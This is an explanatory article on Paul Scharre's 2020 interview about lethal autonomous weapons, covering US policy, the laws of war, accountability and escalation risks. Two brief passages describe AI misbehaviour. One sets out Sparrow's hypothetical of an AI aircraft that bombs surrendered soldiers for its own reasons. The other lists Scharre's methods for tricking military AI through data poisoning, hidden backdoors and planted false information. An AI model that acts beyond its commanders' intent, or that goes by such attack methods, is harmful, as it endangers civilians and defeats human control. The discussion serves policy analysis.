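# Paul Scharre on lethal autonomous weapons: the Future of Life Institute interview of 2020

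## What is this interview, and what is an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human action once someone has launched it or switched it on. A few armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. Governments began to discuss them as a class in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Governments still disagree about what the term covers and which of these weapons, if any, to ban.

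The Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* is a podcast interview of a little over an hour, published on 16 March 2020. The institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including advanced AI. Lucas Perry, the host, opens by asking listeners to keep in mind how the world will handle subtler problems with AI now, and the safety of far more capable systems later, if it cannot agree that AI should not make the decision to kill.

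The question presupposes that such a rule would be good, a position FLI had already taken. Some years earlier it had published an open letter warning of an arms race in these weapons, which Scharre reads from during the interview. FLI's show notes present the choice about letting AI take human life as a precedent for governing AI in general. A year later, the page for *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) sent listeners to a new FLI website on lethal autonomous weapons. Perry is courteous and lets Scharre talk, but FLI campaigns on the subject of the interview.

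Scharre comes from the Pentagon's side of the argument. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. By 2020 he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had written *Army of None*, the book the interview was meant to discuss. The directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them, so he and the host start from different positions. Scharre spends much of the hour laying out other people's arguments for and against, often without saying which he accepts, and he usually uses "one could say" to introduce a view he is reporting.

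### Autonomy as freedom

Scharre describes autonomy as an attribute of a machine or a person, the freedom to perform some task in some environment for some period of time. Children have little autonomy and gain more as they grow up, and an employee may be free to decide some matters but not others. Scharre disagrees with Perry's suggestion that autonomy is a bundle of technologies such as image recognition.

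Scharre's simplest example of autonomy is the thermostat. A person sets a temperature, and the thermostat then turns the heating on and off by itself. Scharre says that it "decides" to do so, but puts the word in air quotes because the thermostat has no free will or consciousness. The example separates autonomy from intelligence, which popular accounts tend to confuse. A thermostat can control a house's heating for weeks without help, even if its mechanism is only a strip of metal that bends when it warms.

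Autonomy grows gradually, as self-driving cars show. Manufacturers add automatic parking, then smarter cruise control, then automatic braking, and the eventual result is a car with no steering wheel. The car need not become autonomous in any particular model year. Scharre sees military robots, which more than 100 countries already had in some form, developing the same way. He adds that even the passenger in a car without a steering wheel chooses where to go. Similarly, people still design, program and launch an autonomous weapon, but autonomy changes the point at which they stop being involved.

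### Three classes of weapon

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine pauses until somebody tells it to go on, like backup software waiting for a click. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene for some period.

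Weapons that keep a human in the loop are called semi-autonomous, and every advanced military has them. A human chooses the target, even if much of the process around that choice is automated. The standard example is the fire-and-forget munition, a missile that steers itself after launch and cannot be called back. Scharre dates these munitions to the Second World War.

Supervised autonomous weapons, with a human on the loop, defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles and rockets. A salvo may arrive too fast for a sailor to press a button for each missile, so the crew switches on an automatic mode that fires at whatever meets preset criteria. Scharre says at least 30 countries have such defences and that they date from the 1980s. The American examples from that decade are the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System.

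Fully autonomous weapons search an area, find targets and attack them with no human able to intervene. Scharre's example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that looks for enemy radars and destroys them. It has been in service since the 1990s. India, Turkey, South Korea and China have bought it, and China has reportedly copied it. In 2020 he considered the Harpy one of a few isolated exceptions and thought wider use of such weapons would be largely new in war. That view is now out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that autonomous drones have since killed soldiers in Ukraine.

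Scharre acknowledges that weapons don't fit neatly into these classes. The thermostat in his example changes class when its owner goes out. A human is on the loop while the owner is home and can override it, but out of the loop once the owner leaves, even though the device and its settings haven't changed. Scharre says, "It's really all about time duration."

Scharre illustrates the point with a car that steers itself along a highway at 70 miles an hour while the driver's attention wanders. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, grasp what is wrong and take the wheel, the car will have travelled about 94 metres and may already have crashed, even though the driver was nominally supervising it the whole time. Scharre cites fatal crashes involving such systems as evidence that people cannot supervise machines in this way.

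Supervision prevents a given mistake only if the harm takes longer to arrive than a person takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. Automatic defences must often fail that test for any single shot, because crews turn them on when attacks come too fast for people to react. An operator can set limits in advance and shut the system down after it has fired at the wrong thing, which may prevent a second mistake but not the first. To the extent that this is tolerable, it is because the system has little freedom and only protects one place against incoming fire. A fully autonomous weapon on a short search of an empty stretch of sea could conceivably do less damage than a supervised one in crowded airspace. Scharre's questions are more useful than the labels "supervised" and "fully autonomous". He asks how long the machine runs before it checks back with a person, what that person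 then knows, and how badly things can go in the meantime.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on what the weapon can do by itself, so it includes supervised weapons. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its operators can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

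Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only targets a person has chosen. Those targets may form a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, is too broad. The Harpy seems autonomous by this test, because "any enemy radar in the area" describes a type.

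The central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further input.

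Three top officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three (two of them the same) must approve it again before it enters service. Three kinds of system are exempt from this review: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels by firing at objects such as missiles rather than at people; and non-lethal systems, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

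This policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Such a requirement would rule out every weapon that picks its own targets, leaving nothing to review. The directive sets out a process for approving these weapons, and a program that completes it may go ahead. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), takes the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. That may well describe current practice, but the directive allows the reviewing officials to approve such a weapon at any time.

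The policy dates from November 2012, and the 2023 revision changed less than its length suggests. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". The revision spells out which weapons need senior review, sets up a working group to support the reviewers and ties the use of AI in weapons to the ethical principles the Department of Defense adopted in 2020. It keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment from the original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

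That phrase has drawn the most criticism. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity in the original. In a 2016 statement at the UN, which Tan cites, the United States said the wording was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. This argument has some merit, since a rule detailed enough for a ship's missile defences would be a poor fit for a drone searching for radars. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken a standard that changes with the setting, and the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate. Campaigners often prefer "meaningful human control", which Tan finds equally ambiguous.

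On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again, within 90 days, as part of a push to speed up military use of AI. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter against a hasty rewrite, and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or curtailed commanders' use of human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text still appears to be current.

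### The dispute over definitions

Even people who write about autonomous weapons professionally disagree about what they are. In CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), Scharre complained, "We have a group of NGOs that have leapt to conclusions," because they wanted to ban killer robots when nobody was sure what those were. In the 2020 interview, he tells Perry that some people who use the term picture "a Roomba with a gun on it" while others picture the Terminator. He says both are probably bad ideas, but for very different reasons.

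Scharre runs into the same problem himself when he says that the weapons "don't exist yet". Perry is understandably confused, since autonomy seems to come in degrees and many weapons already have some. Scharre concedes that he should be more precise, goes back through the three classes and brings up the Harpy, which had by then been in service for more than two decades.

Michael Horowitz, who wrote a report on the definition with Scharre in 2015, was still making the complaint in October 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, he and Lauren Kahn write that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They want people to ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. They attribute part of the 2026 public quarrel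 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to this confusion, because the company's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" meant different things.

Diplomats have moved slowly too. The CCW's expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 that characterises the weapons, but Horowitz and Kahn stress that this characterisation is not yet a definition. The title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) includes a question about the result, "Consensus Without Agreement?".

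Horowitz and Kahn are right that autonomy comes in degrees. Scharre's definition implies this too, since a machine can have more or less freedom in its task, its surroundings and its running time. Horowitz and Kahn have both worked on these questions inside the Pentagon, and their framing suits a government that would rather judge weapons case by case than give up a whole category. But a state that wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons will still have to specify how much autonomy is too much.

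Tan shows why engineering alone cannot determine which class a weapon belongs to. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and sells it as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, a human must still approve each attack. A change of procedure could move the drone from one class to another without any new hardware. Tan would keep the Pentagon's categories but define them more precisely, starting with the "specific target group". Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if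 the swarm violates the laws of war in doing so.

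## Must a human decide whom a weapon kills?

The laws of war determine whether Tan's swarm may go on to hunt the scattered tanks. Scharre also starts from those laws when Perry asks him in the Future of Life Institute interview where to draw the line, and he describes four principles. Armed forces may deliberately attack only military targets, never civilians (distinction). The harm an attack does to civilians must not be out of proportion to its military value (proportionality). Nobody may inflict unnecessary suffering on enemy soldiers, and nobody may attack people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Governments agree that these rules cover autonomous weapons. A weapon that no one could use in keeping with distinction would already be illegal.

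Scharre says the laws of war govern the effects of an attack, limiting whom it may harm and how much, but don't require a human to pick every target. They bind only humans, though. "You can't put a machine on trial for a war crime," he tells Perry, so people remain responsible for obeying the law whatever weapon they launch.

He had worked out what follows from this two years earlier in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), an essay adapted from *Army of None* for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Whoever launches a weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful, and so must know enough about the targets, the weapon and the surroundings to make that judgment. The weapon's freedom must also be limited in time, space, possible targets and means of attack, because the judgment stops being valid once circumstances change. But the person need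 not approve each target. The Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence", in the plural, so one attack can include many strikes. A single human decision could cover a drone that searches one valley for an hour, but not one that roams a country for a month.

The essay is stricter than the interview, adding the principle of precautions in attack, which obliges commanders to take feasible steps to check their targets and spare civilians. Because this rule governs how people conduct an attack, the claim that the law governs only effects is too simple. In the interview, Scharre lays out the case of people who think the laws of war are insufficient, but says he is not arguing this himself.

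### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

People who think existing law is enough point out that a treaty against robots massacring civilians would ban something already illegal. Some add that if machines could one day fight more precisely than people, armies should use them. Scharre reports this view and compares it to the hope that self-driving cars will save lives.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had set out the argument in 2010. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure. It could have better sensors and combine information faster. It would feel no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new facts to an expected story, which may have contributed to the American warship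 Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report any crimes they commit.

Arkin compares his robots with real soldiers, using a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. About 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour.

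These figures show that the human standard is low, but not that a machine would beat it. Scharre usually asks people who expect these weapons to make war humane, "have you ever interacted with a computer?" Arkin did not claim to have built a machine that could beat soldiers, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. A few years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that using such robots might become a moral duty if they outperformed soldiers. He called a ban premature but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

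Heller (2023), a professor of international law, is more confident. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and keeps his temper, and thinks machines will eventually comply with the law better than real soldiers do. Another contributor to the ICRC blog (2018) raised the underlying question of whether the law promises victims the best protection possible or the best protection humanly possible. On the first reading, a better machine should replace the soldier, while on the second, a human keeps the decision even if the human is worse at it.

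Arkin's case is also weaker for some crimes than for others. His list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, which a machine without emotions might well avoid. It also includes genocide and the punishment of whole populations, which leaders order and a machine could carry out without hating anyone. *Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related argument that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide.

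### The landmine precedent

Scharre uses landmines to explain why a weapon that armies could use lawfully may still deserve a ban. The law allowed mines as long as armies marked their minefields and recorded their locations, so that someone could clear them afterwards. Many armies did not, and some scattered mines from the air, which left millions in the ground. A worldwide campaign then led many states to give up anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Convention. The analogous argument for banning autonomous weapons is that there may be careful ways to use them, but armies that have them will not take that care. Scharre calls this argument "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he does not adopt it.

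This argument does not depend on what machines can do. Even if somebody builds Arkin's robot, an army that is losing a war may buy a cheaper one or turn off the safeguards. The comparison with landmines is inexact, though. Mines did much of their harm because they stayed live for decades, whereas a drone runs out of fuel. The Ottawa Convention also does not ban anti-tank mines, which Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, discusses in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). A modern anti-tank mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some count passing vehicles so that they explode when the column is well inside the minefield. Sparrow finds it "hard to get too worried about that". The precedent seems to offer more support for banning machines that target people than for banning machines that target tanks or radars.

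### What a person adds

Some objectors hold that, however accurate a weapon is, a human should weigh the value of a life before taking it, even an enemy soldier's. Scharre suggests on their behalf that the laws of war may not mention this requirement only because nobody had imagined an alternative. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, wanted a human to "decide afresh" each time.

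Heller replies that the people who set an autonomous weapon's targeting rules have already made the decision, so the weapon itself decides nothing. Attacking a target without knowing exactly which one it will be is not new either. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine in range, and artillery crews fire barrages at areas rather than at people they can see. Scharre agrees that soldiers often do not weigh individual deaths. He says that no committee sits down before each one to ask whether it is necessary, and that there is plenty of dehumanisation in war.

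This shows that armies have long fallen short of Heyns's standard, but not that the standard is wrong. Even a soldier who rarely holds back is able to do so. The torpedo is also a favourable example for Heller, since it is used where there are few civilians and its user loses little by deciding in advance, whereas someone using a weapon in a city street would lose much more.

Scharre does accept the argument that autonomous weapons could make repression easier, calling it "very, very valid". A dictator who wants to crush a protest needs people willing to shoot, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. Chinese troops were willing to shoot at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but in parts of the Eastern Bloc that year security forces would not fire on people who might be their friends or relatives.

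Arkin has used a different case, Kent State in Ohio, where National Guard troops killed four students in 1970. His 2014 slides for NDIA, an American defence industry association, showed it with the question "How can we avoid this?" A machine that does not panic might have saved those students. But Arkin's answer does not address Scharre's concern, because a ruler who owns the machines also controls what they will refuse to do. Requiring a human to approve each shot would not fully address it either, because a few loyal operators could replace a regiment, and a ruler can find a few loyal people more easily than a thousand.

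### Who bears the burden of killing?

Scharre weighs the view that humans should stay responsible for killing against the harm this does to them. He mentions post-traumatic stress, suicide, addiction and broken families, as well as moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something that violates one's own conscience. A democracy decides to go to war as a whole, but very few of its people carry that burden afterwards. Anyone who wants a human to make these decisions is choosing that burden for somebody else. Scharre also has the opposite worry, and asks what we should think of a country that fought a war and had nobody sleep uneasily afterwards. He says he has no easy answer.

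His argument assumes that autonomy would lift the burden, which is uncertain. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had much less post-traumatic stress than troops in close combat, but thinks that whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon may still suffer for doing so. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how working in teams with machines could expose soldiers to new forms of moral injury. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, reports that US Army chaplains are already preparing for it.

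Perry suggests that the suffering of war may be necessary because it makes people tired of fighting. Scharre is sceptical, saying that making war more horrible might only produce more horrible wars, and that no army has ever put its soldiers at risk for the sake of fairness. He also says he often hears about "skin in the game" from philosophers but rarely from people who have been in combat. When Perry asks whether he means that veterans' experience does not make them less willing to go to war, Scharre says he does not know.

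His argument about distance is stronger. If the problem were that killing is impersonal, hand-to-hand fighting would be the most humane kind, and the massacres in Rwanda, where many of the killers used machetes, show that it isn't. "Many of the objections to autonomous weapons are objections to war," he concludes. Heller makes much the same point about the demand that soldiers risk their own lives, which would also rule out high-altitude bombing and snipers. He even makes it about the objection he finds most persuasive, that fewer casualties make it easier for democracies to start wars.

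The remark fits those objections, but it doesn't fit the one about repression or the landmine argument, which concerns whether armies can be trusted with this particular weapon. An objection also isn't mistaken just because it applies to other weapons, and Elke Schwarz would probably accept that hers, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), does. She traces "responsibility" to a Latin word for pledging something in return, and takes it to be a relation between people in which those on the receiving end of force count as humans rather than data points. An attack can satisfy every legal test and still fail to treat them that way. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, a question that Scharre's contrast between effects and process leaves out.

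Some people with combat experience do argue for keeping a human in the decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, the force in which Scharre also served. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, and Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. He gave them permission to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

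Ramos's story is an odd one to use in defense of human judgment, and he acknowledges that AI might have changed the outcome by spotting contradictions in the reports. He would let machines inform the decision but not make it, at least in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment on the ground is a prediction about technology, and better machines could prove it wrong. His acceptance of blame after the mistake is a more durable argument, because no machine could have done the same.

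### Whom can we fairly blame?

Scharre thinks humans stay answerable for what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had already asked whether that would always be fair. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction.

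The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and a system that learns will do things they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of a stray shell, but if the machine really chose its target, the officer would be taking the blame for the machine's choice. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to blame. He thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Others call the lack of anyone to hold responsible the "responsibility gap."

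Scharre and Sparrow agree that it makes no sense to put a machine on trial. Scharre infers that the duty stays with humans, but a state can place a duty on someone and still punish that person unfairly. Heller considers the responsibility gap overstated, since the machine only carries out what people have programmed. This argument is weaker when a system has learned from data and its makers cannot say what it will do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads the responsibility along the chain of command. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, looks to existing legal doctrines such as command responsibility, under which commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes. But Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, point out that this doctrine covers violations a commander could foresee, and argue that it will have to change. It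 does not currently cover the unforeseeable violations that trouble Sparrow.

A better reply is to blame the commander for the launch. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, and are culpable if they use one they cannot reliably understand. Scharre's 2018 essay supports the same conclusion, because a commander who knows too little about a weapon cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

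A careful commander may still use a well-tested weapon that kills the wrong people through a fault nobody could have found. That happens with ordinary weapons too, and Sparrow allows for accidents. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. His argument therefore applies to unpredictable weapons rather than all autonomous ones, and in 2007 he accepted that the autonomous weapons then in service resembled artillery. In the Jacobin interview, he takes a similar view of a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. He doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen propane tanks as its target and pointed it at a particular petrol station.

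### Rules about people rather than machines

Scharre proposes starting with the role of humans. He asks which decisions people should still make if armies had every technology they could want, including machines able to make those decisions. He would base limits on what machines ought not to decide, and he distrusts limits based on what they can currently do. Governments began their talks in 2014, early in the rise of deep learning, and a line drawn then could have looked wrong by 2020. It might have banned something that would have spared civilians, or allowed something that turned out badly.

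His historical example is poison gas. He says early bans covered gas in artillery shells but not in canisters, so Germany's first use of gas in the First World War, which came from canisters, was "technically permissible". He is right about the wording of the 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in which states gave up "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread such gases. Roos recounts that German troops released chlorine from more than 5,700 cylinders at Ypres on 22 April 1915.

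The rest needs correcting. The French had used tear-gas rifle grenades in August 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, and Germany had fired tear-gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. Ypres was the first successful large attack with a lethal gas. It was not clearly legal either, because regulations adopted at the same 1899 conference forbade poison in general. When a member of parliament asked about the loophole in May 1915, a minister replied that the declaration mentioned only projectiles but that its object was "obviously" to stop the gas (Hansard, 1915). Both sides later fired huge numbers of poison-gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited, so better wording would probably not have kept them from breaking it.

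This weakens Scharre's example more than his advice about drafting. The Trench explains that the biological and chemical weapons treaties of 1972 and 1993 rest on a "General Purpose Criterion". They ban agents according to the purpose for which someone holds them, so they also cover substances and devices invented after states signed. A rule about human decisions might last in the same way. It would still depend partly on technology, however, because how much a commander needs to know about a weapon varies with how predictably it behaves.

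Meaningful human control is the best-known attempt at such a rule. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and Heather Roff later worked with the group on what such control might require. They wanted predictable and reliable technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and the setting, enough time for a human to act or intervene, and someone accountable. Much of this matches Scharre's conditions of 2018. The requirement that a human be able to intervene goes further than his conditions, because Scharre would let a person approve a bounded attack and then leave the weapon to carry it out alone.

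The word "meaningful" also excludes approval that is only a formality, since a person who approves a list of targets without time to read it is in the loop but controls very little. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics feared that AI was producing targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

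But these requirements are matters of degree, and the phrase sets no threshold for how predictable a weapon must be or how long it may run alone. Heller notes that the 70 states behind a joint UN statement in 2022, including the United States and Britain, disagreed about what the phrase required. He would replace it with "meaningful human certification", in which people test and approve a weapon before it enters service. Certification would be easier to check, but testers cannot know exactly where the weapon will search. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) instead proposes that doctrine as a model for defining control. Commanders would need enough control to be fairly blamed for what the weapon does, but courts and armies would still have to settle how much a commander should have foreseen.

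## Do autonomous weapons make war harder to control, and is there an arms race?

Rules about commanders' judgment work only if commanders can foresee roughly what their weapons will do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre sorts worries about autonomous weapons into two groups. The first is that the weapons may work badly and cause accidents that could kill civilians or make a crisis worse. The second is whether machines should be deciding whom to kill, even if they work well. By December 2025 he was also stressing the danger that machines working as designed may fight faster than people can follow.

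### Weapons that fail

Many AI systems do very well in some settings but much worse when the setting changes slightly, a weakness known as brittleness. Scharre points out that AI would cause fewer arguments if it never worked, just as nobody would debate the safety of self-driving cars that couldn't go anywhere. When a brittle weapon fails, it may attack nothing, which is mainly a problem for the army that bought it, or it may attack the wrong target.

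Autonomous weapons are harder to test than self-driving cars. Carmakers can test their cars on the roads where customers will drive them, and Scharre says some companies had covered 10 million miles or more by 2020. They can then replay that driving in simulations with different light or weather. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said it simulated 10 million miles every day. An army can build simulations too, but it doesn't know what to simulate, because it hasn't fought the next war yet. Its enemy will also try to trick its systems, whereas pedestrians "aren't generally trying to get hit by cars". In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre lists some ways to trick newer systems. An enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from, plant a hidden backdoor in it, or leave false information for it to find, like "cognitive land mines".

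The point about testing is a little weaker now than in 2020, because Russia and Ukraine can test new drones in their current war. A US general quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) said that drones and defences against them now change within weeks. But a drone that works over Ukrainian fields may not work over the sea around Taiwan, and this kind of testing harms the people below.

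Armed forces also skip tests they could run. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. He adds that accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, which gives some idea of how much risk armed forces consider normal.

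The best-known failure of an automated weapon came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American. Scharre writes in the CNAS article that humans were "in the loop" both times but didn't understand how the system worked, partly because of automation. After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

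The Patriot case supports Scharre's warning about accidents, but it also suggests that a human in the loop may not prevent them. Scharre calls the Patriot a simple automated system, so brittle machine learning wasn't the cause either. The Army could at least turn it off. If a fully autonomous weapon made the same mistake while out of contact, nobody could stop it until it ran out of fuel or ammunition.

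### From a malfunction to a crisis

In Scharre's example of accidental escalation, two forces are operating close together at a tense moment when an autonomous weapon shoots down an enemy aircraft and kills people. The government that owns the weapon did not want this, but has to convince an angry opponent that it was a mistake.

He compares this with the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani, the head of Iran's Quds Force, in January 2020. Somebody in the US government chose to carry out that strike. Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, and Scharre was still unsure whether more retaliation would come when he spoke to Perry two months later. He thinks a malfunction could be harder to handle, because the other side might feel it had to respond to protect its pride or its ability to deter future attacks. He doubts that such an accident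 would lead to an entire war.

The comparison may suggest that governments can avoid war even after serious incidents. In 2020 the United States and Iran stopped short of war after a deliberate killing, and a government can at least apologise for an accident. In the same crisis, hours after the missile attack, human error led Iranian air defences to shoot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Autonomous weapons would therefore add to an existing risk, and it is hard to say by how much.

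Scharre made a stronger argument in December 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a social impact. A government can tell its forces that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. The order is vague, but people can understand its purpose and do their best. Scharre isn't confident that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, and he thinks autonomous weapons would have made something like the Cuban Missile Crisis more likely to escalate.

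The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested language models might already be able to reason sensibly about a possible nuclear attack. Scharre replied, "They might, maybe," but asked how reliably they would do it. Nobody has data on what a real surprise attack looks like, so nobody can train or test a system on one. This repeats his point about the next war. Better models don't fully solve the problem, because a model may give excellent answers in every exercise and its owners may still be unsure what it would do in a real crisis.

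### Fighting at machine speed

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that escalates too quickly for people to control. He takes the idea from stock markets, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. These reactions have sometimes contributed to flash crashes, in which prices change dramatically before anyone can intervene. Two armies' automated systems might react to each other in the same way and escalate a conflict.

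Stock markets now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. They work because a regulator can impose them on every trader. In war, nobody has that authority over both sides, so the countries fighting would have to agree on a pause themselves.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Each side might automate to keep up with the other, until both had less control than they wanted. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Some Chinese scholars call the end point a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

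Scharre's own estimates make the danger look slower than its name suggests. He says missiles might still take 20 minutes to reach their targets, a missile exchange might last several hours, and a ground invasion would take days at least. He expects something like a battlefield singularity only in 30 or 40 years. Armies also run out of missiles and drones, unlike a trading program, which can keep placing orders.

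The analogy with markets fits cyberspace better, and Scharre expects people to give up control there much sooner. He gives two examples of malicious software that spread beyond its targets. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was aimed at Iranian centrifuges but infected computers in 150 countries, though its built-in safeguards prevented wider damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. Both cases show that makers can lose control of their software, but neither involved two automated systems escalating against each other, so the evidence for a flash war is still mostly that analogy.

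### Why Scharre saw no arms race

FLI's open letter called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Scharre did not think one was under way in 2020. Any such race would be "a very strange one because no one is building the weapons," he told Perry. He saw armies adding autonomous features to drones and missiles, but struggled to name a programme clearly intended to produce a fully autonomous weapon.

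Scharre was using a definition from political science, in which an arms race means that countries spend more than they normally would to modernise their forces, either overall or on a particular technology. He also wanted people to explain why this would be bad. It might waste money that could have gone to schools or hospitals, or leave the world with weapons that make war more likely or more destructive.

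Perry accepted that there was nothing like the Manhattan Project, but thought the military advantages made massive investment inevitable. Scharre replied that weapons give militaries an advantage only if they work as intended and the enemy can't hack them, so militaries have a strong reason to keep humans involved. He added that bureaucratic politics and domestic arms industries also affect what militaries buy, and that most of the money was still going to traditional vehicles, ships and aircraft.

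This counters the idea that armies want as much autonomy as they can get, but not Perry's prediction about investment. It also depends on control being available. If the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the commander may have to choose between a drone that finds its own target and one that is useless. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that there would be strong competitive pressure to take humans out of the loop, at least in some situations.

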